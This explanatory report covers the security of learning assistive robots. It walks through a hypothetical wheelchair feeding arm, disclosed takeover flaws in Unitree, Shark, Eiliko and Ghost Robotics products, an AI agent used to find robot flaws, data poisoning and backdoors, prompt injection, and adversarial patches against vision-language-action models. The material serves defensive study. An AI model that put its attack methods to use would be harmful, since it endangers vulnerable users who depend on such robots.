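# Cybersecurity of Learning Robots and Assistive AI: Attacks, User Safety and Compliance

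## What learning robots are and where an attacker can reach them

A learning robot is a robot whose behaviour comes partly from data. Engineers train part of its software on recorded examples or on the results of its own attempts, instead of programming every movement by hand. Some robots keep learning in the homes where they work. An assistive system is a device or program that helps a person with daily tasks, mobility, health or communication, such as a motorised arm that lifts a spoon or a voice assistant that reminds someone to take a tablet. Assistive robots that learn are unusually hard to secure, because the person closest to the robot may be unable to move out of its way and may also be unable to eat or stand without it.

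In this report, "the home arm" is an imaginary robot arm in a private flat, mounted on the power wheelchair of a woman who has a spinal injury and cannot lift a fork. The arm feeds her and fetches her medicine from a shelf. When it comes in too fast or from the wrong side, she corrects it by speech or through a phone app, and it moves differently next time. Much of this exists as research hardware. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a portable feeding arm that one man with quadriplegia used at home for five days and ten meals. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes another arm, which fed two people three meals each at home and could also offer a drink or wipe the user's mouth. Neither prototype fetches medicine.

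### From camera image to movement

The home arm has a camera at its wrist, a microphone, a force sensor behind the fork and position sensors in its joints. Their readings go to the policy, the learned rule that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. Here the policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

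$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

At time $t$, the model takes as input the images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ (such as "some rice, please") and the robot's joint readings $q_t$. It outputs an action chunk $A_t$, which is a sequence of $H$ small movements. For example, NVIDIA's humanoid robot model GR00T N1 computes a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds.

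The models output movements in chunks because they are slow. A large VLA produces output a few times a second, while a robot needs commands tens of times a second to move smoothly. A motor controller converts each planned movement into signals for the motors. In FEAST, it runs about a thousand times a second on a separate computer. Until the next chunk arrives, the arm follows movements computed from a picture that is already slightly old.

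The size of these models also affects where they run. Kadam and Parsa found that every model whose makers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre processor, or in the cloud, and that small on-board computers ran only the robot's part of a split system. In Google's Gemini Robotics, which is split this way, a cloud server does the heavy computation in under 160 milliseconds and a decoder on the robot produces the actions. So a wheelchair arm with a capable policy needs either a powerful laptop on the chair or a network link to a distant server, as the home arm has.

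The safety functions around this path are meant to reduce the risk of injury. Nanavati and colleagues' arm aborts a movement towards the face if its sensor measures more than one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. The arm halts if half a second passes without an "all clear" from the watchdog. The stop button plugs into the laptop that runs the rest of the system, so it depends on that laptop's software. FEAST's fork holder has a weak point that snaps under excessive force, and this would work even if an attacker had compromised every computer in the room.

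In Nanavati and colleagues' design, the phone app directs the whole sequence of a meal and lets the user pause the arm, send it back or move individual joints. The researchers chose this design so that users could rescue a meal when something went wrong, and the man who used the arm at home relied on these controls repeatedly. The design also gives anyone who controls the app control over much of the arm.

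### How such a robot learns

Most policies start from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task, usually performed by a person. Training adjusts the model until its output resembles the recorded movements. The amount of data varies widely. Kadam and Parsa report that one early method learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations per skill, while π0, a model built by a company, used about 10,000 hours of robot data, and SmolVLA, a small open model, used 22,900 recordings contributed by its user community.

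Robots can also learn from corrections. An expert may take over when the robot goes wrong, and the takeover becomes a new training example. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes methods that treat a push on the robot as evidence of what the person wants, and adds another kind of correction, in which the person moves an object in the scene instead.

A robot can also learn from rewards, numerical scores for how well an attempt went. RECAP, a training method that Kadam and Parsa review, combines demonstrations, expert interventions and the robot's own attempts, and factors in how much better than expected each action turned out. It roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso.

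Stored memory changes a robot's behaviour without retraining. The robot policy in *VLRLA* (2026) improves during use by drawing on a history of past observations, actions and rewards, while the model's parameters stay fixed. A security check that only compared the model file with the original would miss this change.

An attacker could reach the most robots through fleet learning. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools the attempts of up to 96 robots. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but they supply no new movements after the initial training. The training software copies actions from the successes. It also takes a few seconds of observations from shortly before each failure, finds the successful stretches most like them, and gives those stretches extra weight. The updated policy then returns to the fleet. In tests on robots that had contributed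 no training data, the success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Harmful behavior could spread the same way, to robots whose owners had done nothing unusual.

How much a robot may change matters as much as how it learns. During use, Nanavati and colleagues' arm updates the rule that picks one of seven ways to spear a piece of food. Bad data could make it choose poorly among those seven known movements. FEAST passes spoken or typed requests to a language model, which may propose a new speed (low, medium or high), a waiting time between 5 and 100 seconds, or one of three permitted extra steps. Ordinary software rejects anything outside those limits. A fleet update to a whole VLA policy has no such built-in limit, since it can alter any movement the arm makes.

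### What assistive systems can do to a user

*Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) sorts assistive technology into six types. Each type's tasks give a fair idea of how it could harm someone if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it.

| Type | Usual tasks | What a wrong action could do |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants (Alexa, Siri) | Reminders, information, control of home devices | Disclose conversations, skip a medicine reminder, switch devices on or off |
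| Health monitors | Tracking vital signs, alerting carers | Hide an emergency or raise a false one |
| Companion robots (Paro, Pepper) | Company, conversation, mental stimulation | Mislead or distress someone who trusts the robot |
| Smart wheelchairs | Navigation, avoiding obstacles | Carry the user into danger or strand them |
| Exoskeletons and therapy robots | Moving limbs, retraining movement | Force a joint or cause a fall |
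| Home robots | Fetching objects, watching the surroundings | Strike the user, bring the wrong object, film the home |

The home arm fits several rows because it listens, handles medicine, and brings a hard object within a few centimetres of the user's eyes.

### Safety, security and three properties

Safety concerns harm from faults, mistakes and accidents, while security concerns harm caused on purpose. Nanavati and colleagues and their first community researcher, a man with quadriplegia who helped design the arm, listed things that can go wrong during a meal, such as the user coughing, food dropping off the fork, the local network failing, or the phone running the app no longer working. They were right to plan for these as accidents, but an attacker who makes the network fail can choose when it happens, whereas an accidental failure comes at a random moment.

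A robot can pass every test against accidents and still be dangerous if someone attacks it. For example, a watchdog can confirm that a force sensor is connected without checking that its readings are true. UK-RAS Network's *Security and Privacy in Assistive Robotics* (2023), a white paper from a British robotics research network, argues that a care robot without security is not safe because an intruder could manipulate its data and control its actions.

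Security engineers usually aim for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the home arm's user, confidentiality means that only people with permission learn what the system knows about her, such as what she eats, which tablets she takes and what the camera films in her bedroom. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or commands without authority. The UK-RAS Network discusses integrity as a property of data, and the arm's data include the position of her mouth. Availability means that the system works when she needs it. If it fails, she misses a meal or a dose unless somebody else is there to help.

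Stopping when something goes wrong is usually safe for a factory robot but only partly safe for an assistive one. An occupational therapist who assessed the man in Nanavati and colleagues' home trial found that the robot arm moved him from "dependent" at meals to needing only "supervision". An attacker who could keep triggering the emergency stop would make him dependent again without injuring anyone.

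### Elsayed's threat model

A threat model describes in writing what needs protection, who might attack it and what they are able to do. Elsayed's threat model covers both voice assistants and assistive robots. Its four assets are user data, the system's operation, its communication channels and, for robots, physical safety. Physical safety is a separate objective alongside the three classical security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

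The model then marks four trust boundaries, places where data or commands cross into or out of a part that the designers cannot simply rely on:

- the interface between user and device, open to manipulated speech or sensor input;
- the channel between device and cloud, open to interception and tampering;
- the chain from perception through control to the motors, along which an early error can become an unsafe movement;
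- connections to third-party services, whose interfaces may bring weaknesses of their own.

An attacker can reach the home arm through its microphone and camera, the link to the server that runs the policy, the route from the policy's output to the joints, and any outside service, such as the pharmacy's reminder system.

Elsayed describes three types of attacker. A nearby attacker can play sounds, alter what the cameras see or change the surroundings. A network attacker can intercept, modify, replay or inject traffic between components. A compromised-device attacker issues commands from another device in the home, such as an insecure smart plug or speaker. None begins with full control of the system, though each may gain more control by exploiting further weaknesses.

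Two parts of the model deserve some doubt. First, it treats authenticated user profiles as trusted, but many people may have legitimate access to a care robot, including family members, cleaners, carers, nurses and doctors, according to the UK-RAS Network. Second, Elsayed's table of risks is based on judgement, not incident data. Elsayed rates sensor spoofing against robots as high in likelihood, impact and safety relevance, but rates hostile voice commands as unlikely and of little relevance to safety. The voice rating looks too low for current designs, because the instruction is one of three inputs that determine movement in a VLA model, and FEAST already changes its settings on spoken request.

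### The attacker who supplies the data

All three of Elsayed's attackers act on a system already in use. An attacker can also reach a learning robot through its training, months before delivery and without coming near the user's home or network. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data from which a system learns. It can create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists backdoor attacks on perception, planning and physical action. It also lists memory poisoning, in which false or hostile content enters a system's long-term memory and affects later sessions. The survey catalogues methods from research, so it shows what attackers could do but not how often anyone has done it.

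Robot data is now often shared, which gives attackers an opportunity to poison it. SmolVLA's recordings came from 481 community datasets, and the widely used Open X-Embodiment collection pools over a million recordings from 21 institutions. No manufacturer can have watched every recording being made. Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* that tampered cameras and other sensors can also produce poisoned data. Someone standing near a robot that learns from what it records may therefore influence both its present and future movements.

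### Four points of attack on the home arm

The formula for the policy gives a convenient map, because each of its parts offers an attacker something different.

1. **Links and accounts.** The phone app, the wireless connections, the cloud login and the network between the arm's own computers all carry commands or the means to give them. An attacker here can replace the action chunk $A_t$ on its way to the motors, or log in as the user. The policy may be faultless and make no difference.
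2. **Inputs.** The images, instruction and joint readings in $o_t$ can be false while all the software remains intact. A doctored label might pass one medicine off as another. Prompt injection belongs here as well: text, speech or images that a model wrongly treats as instructions from its user, such as a sentence from the television.
3. **The trained model.** An attacker who reached the training data has changed $\pi$ itself. Every login is then genuine and every sensor accurate, and the arm still moves wrongly when the trigger comes into view.
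4. **Learning after delivery.** The user's corrections, the arm's stored memories and the updates from the fleet keep changing its behaviour once it is in the flat. A hostile correction may look exactly like an honest one, since the arm's purpose is to accept corrections.

An attacker can use several of these points in one intrusion. For example, the attacker could play a false spoken correction through a hijacked smart speaker in the kitchen. If the arm stored the correction, it would keep acting on it even after the user threw the speaker away.

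## Takeover through wireless links, cloud accounts and internal networks

An attacker who can send commands to a robot's motors does not need to fool its AI. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers took over commercial robots through the Bluetooth link that owners use during setup, the maker's cloud service, and the network over which a robot's own programs exchange messages. In most cases, the maker had left out a check on who was sending a command or what that sender was allowed to do. These cases are demonstrations and disclosed flaws, not recorded attacks on users.

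### Wireless setup that accepts strangers

A new home robot usually has no keyboard, so the owner's phone sends it the Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio link. During this setup, the robot accepts instructions from a phone it has never connected to before. A careful design makes the owner prove that they are standing at the robot, for example by pressing a button on it or typing in a code from the box.

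On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw that allows attackers to take over robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1, according to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. BeyondMachines traces the takeover to a combination of three faults. The encryption keys were fixed in the software, so a key from one robot worked on others. The login step was trivial to bypass. The robots also passed the Wi-Fi settings they received to the operating system without cleaning them, so text sent as a setting could run as a command.

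Those commands ran as root, the account with full control of a computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also explains that one mistake affected both robot dogs and humanoids because all Unitree models use firmware (a device's built-in software) from the same codebase.

IEEE RAS quotes the researchers as calling the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and infect them. This is plausible because a hijacked robot has the same kind of radio as the attacker's phone. But TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautioned that real spread would depend on how owners had configured and patched their robots. The researchers had tried and failed to resolve the problem privately with Unitree, which issued a statement on fixes nine days after they published.

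Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a second Bluetooth attack, UniBLEed, in August 2026. It targets the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the robot accepted the opening Bluetooth messages without pairing, but later setup steps required a secret key specific to that robot. Laflamme got the key from Unitree's cloud service, which checked that he had a valid Unitree account but not that the account owned the robot. With the key, he could reach the Wi-Fi setup code, where overlong input overflowed its allotted memory and gave him root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking.

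This wireless takeover therefore depended on a missing check in the cloud. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attacker as needing no pairing or credentials. This is slightly overstated, because the full attack chain required an account, although any account would work.

Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The cloud-assisted attack now requires either an account tied to the target robot or a key the attacker already has, so anyone who collected keys before July may still be able to use them on robots with old firmware. Laflamme also called this attack wormable. He tested its spread on two robots in one room, which is good evidence that it can pass between G1 robots but weak evidence of how far it would spread in a city.

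### Cloud services that do not check who owns a device

Authentication establishes who is sending a command, and authorisation decides whether that sender may give it to a particular robot. A system that authenticates users but doesn't check their authorisation would let anyone with a valid account command every robot connected to it.

Each of Shark's connected vacuum cleaners carried a digital certificate, a file that proved its identity to a cloud service on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A researcher who goes by tokay0 took apart one model, the RV2320EDUS, and extracted its certificate. According to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026), anyone holding the certificate could send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, a geographical cluster of data centres. Tom's Hardware reported that these messages could run root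 commands on the other vacuums. An attacker would need to take apart only one vacuum, which could be their own.

According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), tokay0 tested the attack on only two vacuums, both of which he had bought, and used the certificate from the first to take control of the second. The access included the stored home map, the Wi-Fi password and, on models that have one, the live camera. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that in a separate observation over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a command probe. Many of those devices were probably open to the attack, but he did not take them over.

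tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja, the manufacturer, on 1 March 2026. The company acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the problem when he published on 13 July, according to CyberInsider (2026). The fix came a week later. SharkNinja then told Vacuum Wars, for its *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability. Because the faulty permissions were in the cloud, owners had nothing to install. This is the one advantage of a central mistake: it exposes a whole fleet at once, but the maker can also repair it for the whole fleet at once.

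Companion robots store conversations, as vacuum cleaners store maps and pictures, and an intruder can also alter what the robots say. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) recounts an investigation by The Verge into Eiliko, a small, internet-connected talking robot. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the maker's entire active fleet, along with the profiles that Energize Lab's service had compiled from them. More than 31,000 of the profiles belonged to children. One profile described a woman as isolated and slow to trust her family, information that a fraudster could use.

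The Verge checked these claims on a single new robot. A reporter bought an Eiliko, talked to it for ten minutes, and asked whether it shared what it heard. It replied, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes. He then changed the robot's stored memory and the way its language model responded. The robot began calling the reporter Martha, said that a car crash had killed both parents, and argued that the Earth is flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car.

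Whatever the exact fault in the service, it gave an outsider access to the records and controls of robots he did not own. Azdoufal said that an attacker could have altered all 68,000 robots simultaneously, but this was his judgement of what the access allowed, and the reported changes were to one robot. If a user relies on such a device for company or reminders, an attacker can do harm by changing what it says, even without controlling its motors.

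### Internal networks that accept any sender

A robot runs many programs at once, such as one for the camera, one for planning and one for the motors. They commonly exchange data by posting messages to named channels, and every program listening to a channel receives its messages. ROS 2, the most widely used open-source software for building robots, normally does this through a standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). DDS has security extensions, but the robot's maker has to turn them on. If they are off, a laptop that joins the same network can post messages to the same channels as the robot's own programs.

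Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, describes a vulnerability that he and fellow researcher Ruikai Peng found in Unitree's Go2 robot dog two days after the robot arrived. According to GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database, the robot did not check the identity or permissions of anyone posting to the channel through which users add their own programs. An attacker on the same network could therefore send a program, which the robot saved and assigned to a button on its handheld controller. Pressing the button ran the program as root, and the assignment remained after a restart.

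This attack is less immediate than UniPwn because it requires a button press, which is factored into its severity score (8.5 out of 10). That requirement would do little to protect the home arm's user, because someone who depends on a few buttons to eat will soon press all of them.

Unitree had already hidden the relevant channels in the ordinary version of a later firmware release, so the original attack failed there. On the same day, Laflamme and Peng reached the same vulnerable code, which Unitree had not fixed, by altering the ready-made actions that the Go2's phone app stored on the phone. Unitree has since issued patches, which the pair had not retested when they published. It will probably leave the channel open in the EDU version "due to the nature and requirements of that offering", according to Laflamme. Presumably EDU buyers pay for the ability to program the robot, and the attack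 uses that same feature. Assistive prototypes that research groups build on such robots therefore have the same vulnerability.

A network designed to be internal can still be reachable from outside. In the G1 EDU, a bridge passed messages from the local network to the robot's internal channels without requiring a login, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). An attacker could combine this with a badly protected encryption key and a flaw in file uploads to gain root access without using Bluetooth. Robots from MiR, a maker of industrial mobile robots, had the same kind of weakness years earlier. They exposed their internal message network on every network connection, including poorly secured wireless ones, according to an entry in GCVE (2020).

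Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an INCIBE advisory on three flaws in the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join a live session unnoticed. An attacker intercepting the connection between the robot and its operator could cut the operator off and prevent them from taking back control.

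An assistive robot's safety functions may depend on the same kind of network. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding arm halts when its watchdog program stops sending an "all clear" signal. If the home arm's watchdog sent that signal over a channel open to any sender, an intruder could send it too, and the arm might keep moving after the real watchdog had detected a fault.

The table lists the affected versions and the status of fixes as of early December 2026. It also includes another critical flaw in the Go2, described in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), which lists no known exploitation.

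| Robot and flaw | Affected | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1, H1 (UniPwn) | Models with the shared firmware | Unitree statement on fixes, 29 September 2025 |
| Unitree G1 EDU (UniBLEed) | Firmware through 1.5.2 | Cloud check added July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 (1 September) reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it |
| Unitree Go2 (CVE-2026-27509) | 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 EDU | Patches in 1.1.13; EDU version likely to stay open |
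| Unitree Go2 (CVE-2026-115995) | 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 | Disclosed 24 October 2026 |
| Shark connected vacuums | Devices sharing an AWS region with the extracted certificate | Fixed in the cloud, 20 July 2026 |
| Energize Lab Eiliko | Apparently the whole active fleet | Company would not answer questions |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 | Controller app 5.5.0 | INCIBE reports no solution |

The codes beginning with CVE are entries in the main international catalogue of disclosed software flaws.

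### An AI agent against three consumer robots

People with years of practice found most of these flaws. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue that such practice is no longer necessary. They used CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing, on a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. For each robot, the agent started with the product name and no technical documents. It looked for network and wireless connections, probed them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working attacks. A human operator guided the process and intervened for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's cloud. The team reported 38 flaws after about seven hours of work in total and rated 30 of them critical or high severity.

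All three routes turned up again. The Hookii Neomow lawnmower had a debugging service that gave root access to anyone on the local network. On the robot, CAI found login details for Hookii's message server that were the same on every Hookii robot. The server's administration page still accepted its factory password. From there the team counted 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The team also found that an outside client had stayed connected to the server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The team did not identify the client, which could have been an intruder or someone with a legitimate reason to connect.

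The Hypershell X exoskeleton has two motors that help its wearer walk, which makes it the closest of the three to an assistive system. It accepted a connection from any Bluetooth device in range. The team found 177 commands in the phone app's code, including motor controls. Hypershell's web service also gave out owners' email addresses and usage histories to anyone who supplied a device number, which an attacker could work out from the exoskeleton's Bluetooth signal. Firmware updates carried a checksum, which catches accidental damage, but no digital signature to catch deliberate changes.

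The most worrying of the 12 Hypershell findings is a number conversion that might reverse a motor setting and make the exoskeleton push the wrong way. It is also among the least certain, because the team inferred it from the code and did not produce it on the device.

The researchers reported 17 security findings for the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner. They ran 16 different commands, including motor control, without logging in, and the robot accepted test firmware data without verifying a signature. They infer that someone within Bluetooth range could switch off its suction while it clings to a window. The robot accepts only one Bluetooth connection at a time, so an attacker who connects first can lock the owner out.

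The total of 38 somewhat overstates the number of confirmed security flaws. Two Hypershell findings came only from reading code. For HOBOT, the team inferred an unlocked debugging port from the chip's usual settings, and saw a leak of another company's data once but could not reproduce it. Two more HOBOT items concern compliance with privacy law and have no severity score. The team assigned the scores itself and chose not to request CVE entries because it thinks the CVE system does little to get products fixed. It tried to report the flaws to all three manufacturers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

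Even after these deductions, the core findings are strong. A lawnmower company left a factory password on the server that controls its mowers, and an exoskeleton company let strangers' phones connect to a device worn on the user's legs.

### Whether AI has removed the need for expertise

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that "anyone with access to state-of-the-art GenAI tools" can now find and exploit such flaws. One co-author goes further in *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), published by the security firm IOActive, and writes that the barrier of specialised knowledge "no longer exists". But the study did not test whether novices could do this. The team that guided the agent and knew which of the agent's results to pursue included Laflamme and Peng, who found the Go2 flaw, and a researcher who has been breaking into robots since 2017.

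The time saving is also less impressive than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the same work would once have taken "months". In the discussion section, expert-led assessments of the three robots are estimated to take 33 hours, or about a working week, compared with seven hours for CAI. Neither figure is a controlled measurement. An outside human team assessed the Hypershell exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results.

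CAI's results also depend on how easy its targets were. IOActive itself draws a comparison with a 2017 project in which two researchers found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, including network services without logins, unencrypted communications and unsigned updates. CAI found the same kinds of flaws nine years later. Its results show that the robots it tested were vulnerable, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform against a robot whose maker had fixed the obvious flaws.

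Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, has a commercial interest in its conclusions. It created CAI and develops the Robot Immune System, a defensive product. European funding for that product helped pay for the research, and the paper concludes that defences like it must be upgraded with AI. IOActive also has a commercial interest, because it sells security assessments. Its article overstates one result by claiming that strangers could send commands to the exoskeleton from 70 metres away. The paper takes that distance from the data sheet of a part in the window cleaner. These are reasons to discount the broader claims, but the flaws are still real, and other researchers can run CAI for themselves.

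An incident relayed by Hengesbaugh, a data lawyer, gives the study some outside support. An AI engineer wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a video game controller. He used the coding assistant Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated, and found that he had access to about 7,000 Romo vacuums. The fact that he did this by accident strongly supports the study's claim, although an AI engineer is not representative of the general public.

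AI systems have also become better at finding flaws. In December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Anthropic's Claude models had found 11 of 21 known bugs when given the code without hints. The models had also found new bugs, including one that let any local user of a Mac take full control of it.

AI has probably removed much of the need for robot-specific knowledge, and it has certainly made searching for vulnerabilities easier. But the March study does not show that someone with no technical background could have done the same. A fair test would give the same robots to people without security training, some with an AI agent and some without, and compare what they found. Manufacturers would be unwise to wait for the result before adding missing login checks, since they gain nothing by leaving them out.

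### How common these weaknesses are

Individual cases cannot show what is typical. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots and drones and in the AI software that they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November 2026:

| Measure | Records | Share |
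|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby (robots, drones and AI software) | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Attack possible over a network with no login and no action by the user (robots only) | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix (robots only) | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety (robots only) | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records required physical access to the hardware. For AI software, 90% had a confirmed fix, a far higher share than for robots.

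Such a database contains weaknesses that somebody looked for, found and made public, which affects all of these percentages. Researchers tend to buy popular or affordable robots and look first at the connections they can reach without opening the robot. That would raise the share of remote attacks even if hidden hardware flaws were just as common. The percentages therefore describe disclosed flaws and do not mean that two thirds of robots are open to anyone on the internet.

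The low rate of fixes is also ambiguous, because a record without confirmed evidence of a fix may concern a robot that is still vulnerable, like the Vision 60, or one that the maker repaired without announcing it. The safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen, and the group stresses that it does not represent proven attacks. The security company VicOne also has a commercial interest, as it helped build the database and researchers from its laboratory organise the community.

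Still, the gap between robots and AI software is large enough to matter. A software company can often fix its product on its own servers, as SharkNinja did. A robot maker may have to support several models and firmware branches, deliver the update to machines in people's homes, and make sure it doesn't cause a moving part to malfunction. The home arm's user could also miss lunch while an update installs.

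## False sensor readings and hostile spoken or written commands

An attacker who cannot log in to a robot may still be able to control it by changing what it sees or hears. The robot's policy usually cannot independently check whether its inputs are true, so these attacks work on an unaltered robot and need no trigger planted during training.

### From a false reading to a wrong movement

When the home arm brings a fork to its user's mouth, the policy uses the wrist camera's image to estimate where her mouth is and plans its movements towards that point. If the estimate is three centimetres off, the fork will reach her cheek even if every later step works perfectly. Li and colleagues describe how such errors grow, with a misidentified object leading to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action.

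A momentary false reading may spoil only one chunk of movements, because the arm soon takes a new picture, but a poster on the kitchen wall can appear in picture after picture. Each wrong movement also changes the camera's view, so the arm can drift into positions unlike any in its training data, where its output is less reliable anyway.

Some attacks make the sensor itself give false readings. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), *Phantom Menace* aims patterns of light at a camera and corrupts the data before any digital processing. Another survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), lists this attack as tested both in simulation and on a real robot. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) applies signal injection to lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

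Other attacks leave the sensor working correctly and deceive the model that interprets its data. If someone hangs up a specially designed poster, the camera photographs it accurately but the model draws the wrong conclusion. A second camera might reveal that someone is dazzling the first, but it would photograph the same poster. A different kind of sensor can help in some cases. For example, the one-newton force limit on Nanavati and colleagues' feeding arm should stop the fork soon after it touches the user's cheek, but it would not stop the arm from gently handing her the wrong tablets.

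### The formula for an adversarial input

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model go wrong. The standard formula is

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the correct output. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to this input. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $y$. The size of the change, $\|\delta\|$, cannot exceed the limit $\varepsilon$, which attackers often set so low that a person would not notice the change. "Arg max" means "the value that gives the largest result", so $\delta^{*}$ is the permitted change that causes the greatest error.

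Engineers train a model by adjusting it to make the same kind of loss small. An attacker instead keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image to make $L$ large. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which way to change each pixel. Without a copy, the attacker can design the change on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. To cause one particular wrong action, the attacker replaces $y$ with that action and minimizes the loss.

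An attacker who has not broken into the camera cannot alter every pixel it records. Physical attacks therefore usually use a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene and may be perfectly visible. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the attacker's problem as

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; L_{adv}\big(\{s_t\}_{t=1}^{K},\, \{\hat{s}_t\}_{t=1}^{K}\big)$$

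The patch $p$ must belong to $\mathcal{P}$, the set of patches the attacker could realistically print. The robot's states, such as the positions of its gripper, are $s_t$ without the patch and $\hat{s}_t$ with it. The loss therefore measures how far the patch pushes the robot off course. The attacker designs the patch from only the first $K$ camera frames of the task, then leaves it in place for the rest.

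### Why success on a stored image may not carry over

The pixel values of a stored image never change, so an attacker can tune a pattern to them exactly. In a kitchen, the pattern looks larger as the robot's arm approaches, slants as the wrist turns, and darkens when someone stands in front of the window. The printer and the camera also alter its colours. Any of these changes can make a pattern that worked on the stored image fail.

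In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured the downside of this kind of tuning, using misleading signs for a simulated drone choosing where to land. Signs designed separately for each image fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o on 84.35% of those images but only 48.44% of new ones. Signs designed to work across several images fooled it on fewer of the original images (72.75%) but more of the new ones (71%).

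Patch designers use a method called Expectation over Transformation. A computer generates many versions of a scene with different angles, lighting and noise, then searches for a patch that causes a large error on average. *VLAGuard* (2026) describes such patches as a realistic threat because they keep working across these changes. It also notes that a robot may still recognise an object but fail because the patch has disturbed its estimate of the object's position.

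A robot with several cameras also does not always see the patch in all of them. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object visible to only one camera reduced the task success rate by 14.3% to 18.6%, compared with 31.2% to 39.9% for one visible to three cameras. Wrist cameras were more vulnerable than the overhead camera, probably because they supply more of the detail needed for the task. This is a concern for the home arm, whose only camera is on its wrist.

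*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of physical attacks to trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy, which can partly make up for a bad decision by the model. But its patches still worked in a small test on a real robot, even though the attackers had no access to the model. The robot failed all nine trials, three for each of three tasks.

### Printed patches in front of real arms

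In a larger physical test, Wang and colleagues printed an 18-centimetre square patch, mounted it roughly facing an overhead camera, and used OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA model, to control an industrial arm. The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

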